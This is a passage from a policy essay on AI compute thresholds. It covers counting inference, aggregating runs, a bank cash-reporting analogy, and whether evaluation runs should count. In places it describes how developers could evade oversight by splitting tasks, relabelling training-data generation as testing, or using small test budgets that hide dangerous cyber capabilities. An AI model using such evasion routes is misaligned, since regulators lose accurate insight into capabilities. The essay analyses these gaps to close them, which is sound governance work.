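Other recent work supports the broad pattern. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that larger models can solve larger and harder versions of a problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that smaller models can beat larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks if they use inference well, but says this depends on the task and the search or checking strategy. Model size appears to matter most for problems at the limit of what a model can solve, while extra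 inference helps with problems within that limit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with Ord that extra inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can solve at all.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a test case

In a poster presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Caparelli Piochi argues that training thresholds no longer track capability. According to the poster, DeepSeek trained R1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold, yet R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. A developer could therefore reach the frontier without extra scrutiny by combining a small training run with a lot of inference.

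R1 is good evidence that a model below the threshold can match a leading one, but weak evidence that inference was the reason, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers. The poster doesn't compare how many tokens the two models used or give o1's training compute. If o1 took much more compute to train, R1 may have caught up through better training methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* favours this explanation, saying that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute by using it more efficiently.

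The gain of DeepSeek's R1 over an ordinary model is hard to split between its training and its longer answers. DeepSeek's later reasoning training taught the model to make good use of long answers, so each might have helped little without the other.

To separate the effect of inference from that of reasoning training, a researcher would need four scores: with short and long answers, before and after the training. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 20% with short answers and 25% with long ones before the training, and 35% and 70% afterwards. Inference alone adds 5 points, training alone adds 15, and the other 30 appear only when the developer combines them. The poster contains no such breakdown for R1, so readers can't work out from it how much of the gain came from inference.

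Ruiloba Portilla cites a rough estimate of the two effects combined, in which reasoning models performed as well on three benchmarks as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. If that held for R1, it would perform like an ordinary model trained with 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. Caparelli Piochi's concern about models below the threshold would then be justified, however much each effect contributed.

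The poster also cites a result that better isolates the effect of inference, in which smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models 14 times larger that run at standard settings. The larger model took 14 times as much compute to train if both learned from the same amount of text, and almost 200 times as much if both followed the Chinchilla ratio. But the larger models didn't get the extra inference, so the result doesn't mean that the smaller ones had more potential.

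Counting R1's inference toward the threshold would not have solved the problem, because R1 could match o1 from the start. At 10^15 FLOP per answer, it would have passed 10^25 FLOP only after 6.5 billion answers.

### Algorithmic progress

Training thresholds could also be failing for a reason unrelated to inference. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits rapid algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more ability out of each operation.

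Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, notes that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more. The company has not published figures for each model, so outsiders can't tell which ones fall below 10^26.

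Adding inference to the total would not capture algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer releases two models a year apart. Each takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and gives a billion answers a day, but the second is much more capable because of better methods. If each answer takes the same compute, the two have the same total, with or without inference. If the new methods also reduce the compute per answer, the more capable model has the lower total when inference is counted.

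IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has recommended since June that the threshold for large developers be lowered to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish argues that the current threshold may miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for efficiency, but its proposal looks less self-serving because it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors.

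Kaplan's data support the view that training methods make models more capable, though they don't rule out that inference does too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan explains that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must come from something after pre-training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pre-training result.

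Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this, and the European and Californian rules already count it. But o3 is also a reasoning model that uses more inference, and Anthropic tested the models in different configurations. The scores therefore don't show how much of the gain would remain if every model used the same number of tokens. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. These models combine new training with longer answers, so its results don't separate the two effects either.

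Training compute still matters as algorithms improve. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations help more in larger training runs. In one example with made-up numbers, a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A developer with more compute would therefore gain more from the same idea. Training compute could keep separating stronger models from weaker ones at any one time, even as the amount needed for a given level of ability falls.

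A threshold that included inference would also become outdated, because the cost of reaching a given capability level through inference falls quickly too, as Epoch AI points out. Regulators would then have to revise two estimates of how much capability a given amount of compute provides, one for training and one for inference.

### Runs that help to make the next model

Running a model has a lasting effect on ability when a developer trains on the outputs, as *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes for reinforcement-learning rollouts.

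AlphaGo Zero, the Go program discussed earlier, shows how much of a temporary gain can become permanent. It started with no knowledge of Go strategy. Over 40 days and 29 million games, DeepMind repeated the cycle of search and training more than 1,000 times, by Ord's estimate. With search, the program then had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. Search during play accounted for more than 2,000 of the program's points. Without it, the final network still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional, because it had learned from the earlier searches.

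A language model could improve in a similar way if a developer let it reason at length, trained a new version to give the same answers directly, and repeated the process. Ord thinks this could lead to rapid gains but might stall early. In October 2025, he noted that no laboratory had been seen to do it successfully with language models. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla judged that falling inference costs and smaller models had created the conditions for it, although no one can tell from public data whether any laboratory is doing it.

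Even when runs change a model, the extra compute may add little capability. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training. Ord estimates that this reinforcement learning used about 10^26 FLOP, but says performance did not seem to improve much.

This third use is the best reason to count inference like training, but the existing rules on synthetic data and rollouts already cover much of it. A wider total would mostly add runs whose outputs nobody trains on. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a company might disclose its compute use. In the example, serving customers takes 19% of the company's compute, and the company later trains on the outputs of 2% of that compute. Only about 0.4% of its total compute goes to customer runs that also supply training data.

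Models can also improve their successors by doing research, without supplying any data. Villalobos and Atkinson suggested in 2023 that companies might use extra inference to speed up their own AI research. According to IT之家, McCandlish now expects that progress may accelerate as AI does more work on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

This is a real link between internal deployment and capability, but a sum of FLOP would measure it poorly. Suppose a developer's agents use 10^23 FLOP to find a technique that halves the compute needed for its next model, from 8 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25. The European annex would probably exclude the agents' work as research. Including it would raise the new model's total by only 0.25%, to 4.01 × 10^25, still about half the compute the same ability would have required without the discovery. If the agents had used ten times as much compute and found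 nothing, the total would have been higher without the model being any more capable.

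## Whose runs to add up, and over what period

When a developer's agents search for a better training method, a regulator could count their compute towards a total for the model the agents run on, the project, the company or the data centre. The same work would be a large share of one total and a negligible share of another.

Any rule on aggregation has to specify which runs to add together, over what period, and who must add them up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that thresholds first match the regulation's purpose and then take practical concerns into account. Its examples include thresholds based on a developer's number of employees and on the cost of a model's compute. The same advice applies to choosing which runs to add together, because a total that helps a grid planner may be useless to someone looking for a secret research project.

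### Four cases

The four cases below use invented numbers. Three of them involve the example model with 100 billion active parameters, which takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

- A small model has a billion users. It has 5 billion active parameters, so each token takes 10^10 FLOP. If every user asks ten questions a day and each question takes 1,000 tokens, the model uses 10^23 FLOP a day.
- Thousands of firms run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. If 5,000 firms each process 200 million tokens a day on the example model, each uses 4 × 10^19 FLOP a day and together they use 2 × 10^23.
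- A developer secretly puts 10,000 agents to work on one problem for 100 days. At 50 tokens a second each, they use 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP a day and 8.6 × 10^23 in all.
- A customer of the developer's online service spends heavily on one problem, putting 50 billion tokens into it over a month. That takes 10^22 FLOP, as much as ten million ordinary answers of 10^15 FLOP.

Repeated runs can achieve what a single run could not by concentrating compute on one problem, and only the secret project and the heavy customer do this. But they are the smaller cases. The small model's users consume as much compute in nine days as the secret project does in 100.

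### What each total would show

Suppose a law set one threshold at 10^25 FLOP of inference a year for a model or a developer, and another at 10^21 FLOP for a single task. The table assumes that the heavy customer's provider serves a trillion tokens a day.

| Case | Total for the model | Total for the task | Total for the developer | Total for the facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, a billion users | Passes 10^25 after 100 days | 10^13 per question | Passes 10^25 after 100 days | A busy site |
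| Open-weight model, 5,000 firms | Passes 10^25 after 50 days, but nobody knows | Known only to each firm | Nothing for the original developer, 1.5 × 10^22 a year for each firm | Scattered over many sites |
| Secret project, 10,000 agents | Adds 8.6 × 10^23 | Passes 10^21 in about three hours | Hidden in a large company's total | Visible only at a dedicated site |
| Customer with one large task | 1/600 of the month's total | Passes 10^21 in about three days | 1/600 or less | Hidden |

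A compute total for each model mostly measures how popular the model is. If the small model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the European threshold. Its total still crosses the threshold on day 100, or on day 200 with half as many users.

It is also hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, and suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead. Otherwise a developer could release a slightly changed version of the small model every 60 days, and each version would stop at 6 × 10^24 FLOP without reaching the threshold.

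Nobody can calculate the total for the open-weight model, because the original developer doesn't see the runs and each firm sees only its own. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI while it is in use, finds that a model running offline on someone's own machine has no shared monitoring at all. Many small deployments may still together use about as much compute as one very large one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes a growing shift towards running models on local or private hardware, so the part that nobody can count may grow.

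A total per task catches the two concentrated cases and leaves out ordinary chat, but it depends on what counts as one task. In the secret project, each agent uses about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP over the 100 days. If the developer treats each agent's work as a separate task, all 10,000 stay below a tenth of the limit. The customer could similarly avoid the limit by splitting the problem across eleven accounts.

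Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose an even narrower unit, the single request. They would count the compute used on one request and exclude the total needed to serve all users. If a request used far more compute than normal, the regulator would convert the excess into equivalent training compute and add it to the model's figure.

Their proposal depends heavily on how "normal" is defined, as their worked example shows. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they assume a normal level of about 10^11 FLOP and a developer who uses 10^15. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and conclude that the model should count as a 10^26 model. But such a model needs roughly 10^11 FLOP to produce one token. A request of 10^15 FLOP would be an answer of about 5,500 tokens, which is ordinary for a reasoning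 model. Read literally, the proposal would put a great many models over the threshold for giving long answers to ordinary questions. It would also miss the secret project, whose agents could make millions of modest requests. A workable limit needs a realistic baseline and a unit larger than one request.

A total per developer usefully includes internal work, but a large company's total is so big that this work would barely change it. By the earlier rough estimate, OpenAI's chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a day, so the company would pass an annual limit of 10^25 in about eight hours. The secret project would be about 1/3,500 of the daily figure. Regulators already know that OpenAI is a very large AI company, so they would learn little from its total.

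A company could also split its work among subsidiaries or partners. Casper and colleagues close this loophole by treating several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. Their rule doesn't cover the 5,000 firms running the open-weight model, because those firms have no agreement with one another.

Facility totals are the easiest to collect but the least useful for identifying what the compute was for. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the Biden order's reporting rule for clusters applied to those with fast networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations a second. Forethought points out that inference is much easier than training to spread across locations. An operator could split a secret project among ten sites that also serve customers.

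Cloud companies can do somewhat better than a meter on the building, because they can estimate how much compute each customer uses, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes. Each customer's total is an upper bound on any single job. If a customer used 10^20 FLOP in a month, the cloud company can rule out a task of 10^21 FLOP during that month without looking at what the customer did. The bound holds only within one company, though. Erben and colleagues warn that a determined developer could split a training run across several cloud companies, and inference is easier to split.

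### Counting the same compute twice

Several companies may reasonably count the same run. For example, Google's cloud platform hosts Anthropic's models. If a travel agency builds a booking assistant on one of these hosted models, a single answer that takes 10^15 FLOP could appear in Anthropic's total as the developer, in Google's as the host and in the travel agency's as the deployer. A regulator who added the three reports together would get 3 × 10^15 FLOP, three times the compute used.

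Purchased training data causes the same problem. Casper and colleagues would have a developer count the queries it buys from an outside provider while building a model, and estimate their compute if the provider doesn't disclose it. The provider could count the same queries as customer use. If a developer buys ten million answers at 10^15 FLOP each, 10^22 FLOP goes into both the developer's training total and the provider's deployment total.

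As with the synthetic dataset that counted toward five models, the overlap causes a problem only when someone adds the figures together, in this case to get an industry total. The safest rule for that total is to count each operation once, at the chip that performs it. But the company that owns the chip may not know what the operation was for, so this rule is better for measuring volume than risk.

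### How long to keep counting

A total with no end date grows for as long as anyone uses the model. At 10^23 FLOP a day, the small model would pass the American figure of 10^26 after 1,000 days, just by staying in use that long. If the total covered only the last 365 days, it would level off at about 3.7 × 10^25 and fall if people switched to something else. Popularity alone could still push the model well above 10^25.

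Calendar-year limits are simpler to administer than rolling ones but easier to exploit. If the secret project starts on 1 November, 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP falls in the first calendar year and 3.4 × 10^23 in the second. Neither amount exceeds a limit of 6 × 10^23 FLOP a year, but the total over a rolling year does.

Shorter periods are better at revealing bursts of activity, but only if the compute is totalled for a suitable unit. The 88-hour Navier–Stokes effort would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP on the example model. For a service handling a trillion tokens a day, that is 0.04% of the annual total and about 2% of a weekly one. Someone watching the model's total would be unlikely to notice the effort over either period, whereas a total for the project would include nothing else.

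The natural period for a task runs from its start to its finish. The developer decides when a task starts and finishes, so a rule would need a fallback, such as treating work on the same goal within 90 days as one task.

### Objections to each premise

The assumption that the amounts are comparable holds for huge audiences but not for the concentrated efforts that might produce a dangerous result. The secret project uses about a tenth of the example model's training compute. A threshold on each model's total compute that was low enough to catch the project would also catch the small model after nine days. A separate limit for each task avoids this problem because it doesn't compare the project's compute with the compute used by a chatbot's whole audience.

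Ord's main objection, in the essay for Forethought, is to the premise of comparable effect. Training thresholds are meant to identify "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A regulator can classify a model from its training, and the classification applies to every copy. If inference counted, the classification would depend on what people did with the model. One firm's copy might exceed the threshold because the firm ran it for weeks on a single problem, while an identical copy that another firm used to sort email stayed below it.

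*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* argues the opposite, that leaving out inference makes policymakers underestimate what a model can do. It proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. Ord's exchange rate has a similar form, and both make sense only for the compute used on one task, not for a total across all users.

The law can regulate uses as well as objects. Heim and Koessler say that risks arising from how people apply a model, such as discrimination in hiring, call for rules on the application. They add that compute thresholds will usually make little sense for such rules, which should depend on the type of application instead. European law already has a more direct measure of reach than compute, which is the number of users. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average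 monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act lists the number of users among the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk.

Ord suggests a compromise that keeps the model as the unit. The threshold could cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also those above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose later training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. This would account for what a model could achieve with heavy use before anyone uses it that way. Ord concedes that the rule would be more complex and less clear-cut. Since developers now routinely train models to reason at length, the lower figure might become the real threshold for most of them.

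Counting use would be a problem for the third premise, attribution and measurement, because developers would lose advance notice that they will cross a threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will exceed a threshold. If use counted, the small model might pass 10^25 FLOP after 100 days, after 1,000 days or never.

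This objection is much weaker for internal runs, because the developer controls them. A company that assigns 10,000 agents to a project for 100 days can multiply those numbers before it starts. For models in continuous training, where the decision to train can't be tied to a single run, Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider notify the regulator when it commits to a plan that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set time. The same rule could apply to a planned agent project. The developer would have to update its forecast if a project began small and grew after an early success.

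Providers also have some advance control over how much computation customers use. OpenAI, for example, limits how many tokens each organisation can process per minute on each model. With a limit of a million tokens a minute, a customer of the example model would need at least three and a half days to reach 10^21 FLOP on one account. The provider therefore knows the most a customer could use in a given period, though not how much they will use, and could require notice before raising the limit.

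In their JRC study, Erben and colleagues raise the question of who should be responsible for extra inference. They say it happens downstream, after the developer has handed the model over, and therefore falls outside thresholds aimed at model developers. They concede that combining training and downstream inference in one threshold might be useful "depending on the context", but do not specify which contexts.

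The argument is convincing for the open-weight model, where the original developer would otherwise be responsible for the runs of 5,000 strangers. It is less convincing for the heavy customer, whose runs take place on the developer's own service. It doesn't work for the secret project, where nothing is downstream because the same company trains the model, runs the agents and decides what they work on. Internal use is probably the best candidate for the context that the study leaves open.

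Providers can measure compute more easily than they can attribute it to a particular task. Ansari reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already meter every call to the models they serve, usually with separate counts for input, output and reasoning tokens. A provider could convert those counts into approximate FLOP, but they don't show whether two calls belong to the same task. To find out, the provider might have to read what its customers write, and Ansari considers monitoring individual queries legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. A developer counting its own agents' work would not have to read any customer's messages.

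A limit per task would also be easier to justify if crossing it had modest consequences. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures of risk should lead to less burdensome duties. A developer whose project passed 10^21 FLOP might only have to notify the regulator of the project's purpose, and the regulator could then decide whether to ask for more information.

### How American banks add up cash

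Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which gives anyone who wants to avoid a report a reason to split a large transaction into smaller ones. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, the federal rule as it stood in August 2026, requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that cash in, or cash out, exceeds $10,000 in one business day. The rule treats all of a bank's domestic branches as a single institution.

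Suppose a customer deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon. If the bank knows about both deposits, it must file a report. It doesn't have to if the second transaction is a withdrawal, because banks total cash in and cash out separately, or if the second deposit arrives during the next business day. However, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) prohibits structuring, which means arranging transactions to evade the reporting requirement. A customer who waits a day to avoid a report breaks the law even though neither deposit triggers one.

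FinCEN, the Treasury bureau responsible for the rule, has still had to address difficult cases. In one, a customer used two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the company knew about both. FinCEN's answer started from what the institution knows. In another, FinCEN explained how a bank should add up one day's deposits into three accounts, one of which belonged to the customer's wholesale food business.

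The rule is workable because every part of the sum is definite. The unit is a dollar in cash, which is worth the same at every branch. The institution that handles the money makes the report. The period is one business day, and weekend deposits count toward the next one. A deposit of $11,000 leads only to a report, and nobody presumes that the customer is a criminal.

Compute lacks most of these conditions. A FLOP is a uniform unit of work, but 10^22 FLOP used to answer recipe questions has little in common with 10^22 FLOP used on one hard problem. The developer, the host or the customer could be the one who reports. A project can last an afternoon or half a year, so no period is as natural as the business day is for cash. A total per model also groups the wrong runs together. The cash rule adds up one person's transactions, but a total per model combines the runs of all its users, as if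 a bank had to file a report whenever its customers together deposited more than $10,000.

The closest equivalent would add up one customer's calls to one provider over, say, 30 days. This would catch the heavy customer even if they used eleven accounts, as long as the provider knew the accounts belonged to the same customer. Like the cash rule, it would miss a customer who split the work among several providers. It would also catch ordinary businesses. A shop chain whose chatbot gives a million answers a day at 10^15 FLOP each would use 3 × 10^22 FLOP a month, three times as much as the customer with one large task.

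Ansari considers financial monitoring the closest of three models for governing inference, ahead of drug-safety and aviation reporting, but says none fits exactly. Ansari draws three lessons from financial monitoring. It depends on well-defined intermediaries, regulators have to recalibrate its reporting thresholds over time, and it can track money moving abroad only because more than 200 jurisdictions have spent some thirty years building ways to cooperate. Compute has no comparable network, and a single query may start in one country and run in a data centre in another.

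The secret internal project comes closer to the cash rule's conditions than any other case. One company runs all the agents and knows what they are working on, so it doesn't have to guess whether two accounts belong together. The regulator would still have to define a project and choose a period. It would also need a ban like the one on structuring, so that a developer couldn't avoid a report by labelling one project as five separate ones.

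## Whether evaluation runs should count

A rule that made developers report large internal projects could also cover safety tests. A developer might use 10,000 agents to test whether its model can break into a computer network, and nobody could tell this project from a secret research effort by FLOP alone. Regulators want developers to do this testing, and counting it toward a threshold or a limit could discourage it.

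### The incentive to test less

Suppose the European total included purely diagnostic evaluations, which the Commission now leaves out. The example model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, and every test would use up some of that margin. The developer could stay below the threshold by testing less, and so avoid the duties that come with reaching it, including the duty to evaluate the model.

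Ordinary tests would be unlikely to push the developer over the threshold. The 1,000-task evaluation takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so the developer could run it 5,000 times before using up the margin. Even 50 such evaluations on each of 20 checkpoints would use only a fifth of it. The incentive to test less matters only for a model that finishes training just below the threshold, because a developer already above it would lose nothing by testing more.

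Agent evaluations with large budgets could use up the margin much faster. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt used that many tokens, an evaluation with 1,000 tasks and ten attempts at each could take 10^23 FLOP on the example model, 500 times as much as before. Ten such evaluations would use the whole margin, and running 50 on each of 20 checkpoints would take 10^26 FLOP, about 11 times the training compute.

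These are upper limits, because many attempts finish early and a provider can cache much of the input. A large developer could still afford many attempts, since 10,000 would cost roughly $100,000 at AISI's average of about $10 a run.

A cap on research compute would affect every developer under it, even those whose models are far below a threshold. Larsen and Dean want AI companies to limit the compute they use to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Suppose a company performs 10^26 FLOP a month, so the cap is 1.5 × 10^25, and its evaluations take 10^24. If the evaluations count, they use a fifteenth of the capped budget, and every test the company drops frees compute for building more capable models. If they don't count,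 the company can expand its testing with compute from uses outside the cap, such as customer service.

In their proposal, Larsen and Dean put evaluations in the same category as internal coding agents and reinforcement-learning rollouts, then divide that category into capabilities work and safety work. Work that improves both counts as capabilities work, so a safety test that also helps researchers improve the model could count toward the cap.

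### Why small budgets give misleading results

A developer that wanted to save compute could lower the number of tokens allowed per attempt instead of cancelling tests. Outsiders are less likely to notice a lower token limit than a missing test.

Even a developer with no reason to save compute may test a model with one inference budget and later sell it with a larger one. Caparelli Piochi's poster calls this problem evaluation staleness and gives the example of a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the training threshold. Tested alone with a standard budget, the model scores below the level considered dangerous. In use, the agent can run code and search the web, so it keeps looking for weak points, tries attacks and reads about newly disclosed vulnerabilities.

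In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how token budgets affect evaluation scores. They gave six models 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models could replace earlier work with a summary when it grew too long, and could submit up to 999 answers. The researchers also analysed two sets of AISI's cybersecurity tests, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Scores kept rising at budgets well above the usual ones on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the software test TerminalBench.

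AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures models' time horizons in cybersecurity. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, without changing the models, increased the estimated horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to 4 hours.

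Progress also appears faster when models are tested with a larger token budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A regulator who saw only the low-budget scores would underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

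Some abilities don't appear at all in a test that allows few tokens. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, AISI would have seen no model complete it.

Longer tasks may need much larger budgets. According to AISI, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take a person an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs, one model used up to a billion tokens, as many as the entire 1,000-task evaluation.

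Larger budgets don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores eventually levelled off on the benchmarks studied. The cybersecurity models received feedback showing when they had solved a task, and so whether to keep trying. An attacker can often get similar feedback from the target system, but someone planning a biological experiment may wait weeks for a result. AISI suspects that extra compute helps less when feedback is missing, slow or unreliable.

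In cybersecurity, though, the evidence for large compute budgets is strong. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two simulated attacks and finds that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, with no plateau. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. The last few points of performance therefore take the most compute to measure, and a developer trying to save compute would probably give them up first.

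### Testing at the largest budget

Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget that users can choose for one call to a model, and run dangerous-capability tests at that budget. Regulators could add the requirement to the EU's Code of Practice as a technical annex, and national AI safety institutes could adopt it in their own test procedures.

For agents, the test budget has to cover the whole task and not only each call, because one task can involve hundreds of calls. McFadyen and colleagues limited each call to 16,000 reasoning tokens but allowed millions of tokens per attempt. A developer could test with the largest budget for each call and still stop the agent after ten calls, long before a customer would.

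A provider may not know the largest budget for a whole task either, since customers can often keep an agent running for as long as they are willing to pay. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi would rely instead on information disclosed in the document published with the model. AISI is working on a more practical stopping point, the "minimum informative budget". Evaluators would raise the budget until doing so no longer helped the model solve harder tasks. If they ran out of money first, they could report the score as a lower bound and note that it was still rising.

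Testing at several token budgets needn't use much more compute than testing at the largest one. If evaluators record how many tokens each attempt has used when it succeeds, a run with 50 million tokens also shows what the model could do with 1 million or 10 million. Separate tests may give slightly different results, because a model told that its budget is small might work differently.

### When a test feeds training

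The main argument for counting some evaluations is that they can be used to improve a model. Developers can choose a checkpoint by its scores, add training data for tasks the model did badly on, or train on its successful attempts. If the law exempted anything called an evaluation, developers would have a reason to call generating training data an evaluation.

Suppose the developer of the example model has it write 5 trillion tokens of solutions to coding problems, then trains it on the best 1%. Writing the solutions takes 10^24 FLOP and the extra training takes 3 × 10^22, which brings the model's total to about 1.003 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. If the developer could call the first step a coding evaluation, the total for the same work would be 9.03 × 10^24, below the threshold.

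Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the same danger for a cap on research compute. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They also think it is unimportant to classify activities correctly if they need very little compute. Most question-and-answer tests would fall into this group, but large agent evaluations might not.

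In the JRC study, Erben and colleagues warn against leaving a training technique out of the compute total just because its purpose is safety. Such techniques can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are often hard to separate. Exempting techniques by purpose would therefore make the total less coherent and less useful.

Their warning concerns training, but the same problem arises when safety tests produce training data. A developer might test whether its model can break into a simulated network, then use the transcripts to teach it to recognise attacks. That training could also make the model better at carrying out attacks. Under the JRC test, the developer's motive doesn't matter, so a safety test and a coding test get the same treatment.

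An exemption limited to tests with "no effect on training" could be too narrow. Most useful tests affect training somehow, because people read the results and act on them. If that counted as an effect, a developer could keep a safety test exempt by doing nothing about the problems it found. A better rule would count tests when their outputs, or scores that automatically select the training data, go into a later training run. Tests that affect training only through the lessons researchers draw from them would stay exempt, as they are under the Commission's guidelines. Using test results to choose a checkpoint would remain a borderline case.

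### Three possible treatments

A regulator could exempt all evaluation, exempt only tests whose results aren't used in training, or have developers report evaluation compute separately without counting it toward any threshold. Each option works differently for a developer and for an outside evaluator such as AISI, which tested a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

| Treatment | Developer's own tests | Outside evaluator's tests |
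|---|---|---|
| Exempt all evaluation | The developer has no reason to test less, but can relabel data generation as testing | The developer has no reason to limit access, but could train on the transcripts without counting the compute |
| Exempt only tests that don't feed training | The developer must track what happens to transcripts and scores | The evaluator can't see what the developer does with them, so the developer must track them |
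| Report evaluation separately, outside any trigger | Testing brings no extra duties, and an unusually large figure invites questions | Tests on the developer's servers get their own entry, and tests elsewhere need only state their budgets |

If evaluations counted in full, developers would have a reason to refuse access to outside evaluators or offer them only a small token budget. An outside evaluator that ran ten of the large agent evaluations on the example model could push it to the European threshold without any decision by the developer. Under a research cap, the evaluator's tests would count against the same limit as the developer's own projects.

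The problem would be worse for evaluators working inside a company. Anthropic plans to embed several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If they run tests on Anthropic's chips, the company's records will list that compute alongside its own. Recording outside evaluators' compute separately would show how much testing they were able to do and stop a developer from presenting their work as its own.

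Exempting tests that don't feed into training requires more paperwork, but the log that Larsen and Dean propose already has a field for whether each inference job does. An outside evaluator could also ask the developer to keep no transcripts, so that nobody could train on them. The developer could still respond to the published results, which is usually what the evaluator wants.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute. A separate line for evaluation runs would fit this broader proposal, but it would need to be more specific than Larsen and Dean's internal-inference category, where tests would be hard to distinguish from coding agents and rollouts.

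For a training threshold, a separate line for evaluation compute is probably the best option if it includes one rule from the narrower exemption. When test outputs become training data, the developer should move the compute that produced them into the training total. In the coding example, that would put the model back above the threshold. If the developer didn't move it, the evaluation line would still show 10^24 FLOP, as much as 5,000 ordinary evaluations, and a regulator could ask what the testing was for.

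A cap on research compute is harder to reconcile with testing. Westover and Sheffield would exempt narrow safety work, but say that regulators could drop the exemption if it proved too hard to apply. Safety tests would then compete with capabilities research for compute again. Regulators could instead give companies a separate compute allowance that they could use only for testing.

Publishing evaluation compute could also tempt developers to inflate it. A company could appear very careful by running the same easy test thousands of times. AISI wants evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, which would help readers judge whether a low score reflects the model's ability or those limits. A developer could report these limits with its evaluation compute, along with the number of attempts per task and whether scores were still rising when the tests stopped.

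## Reporting a developer's total compute, and checking the figures

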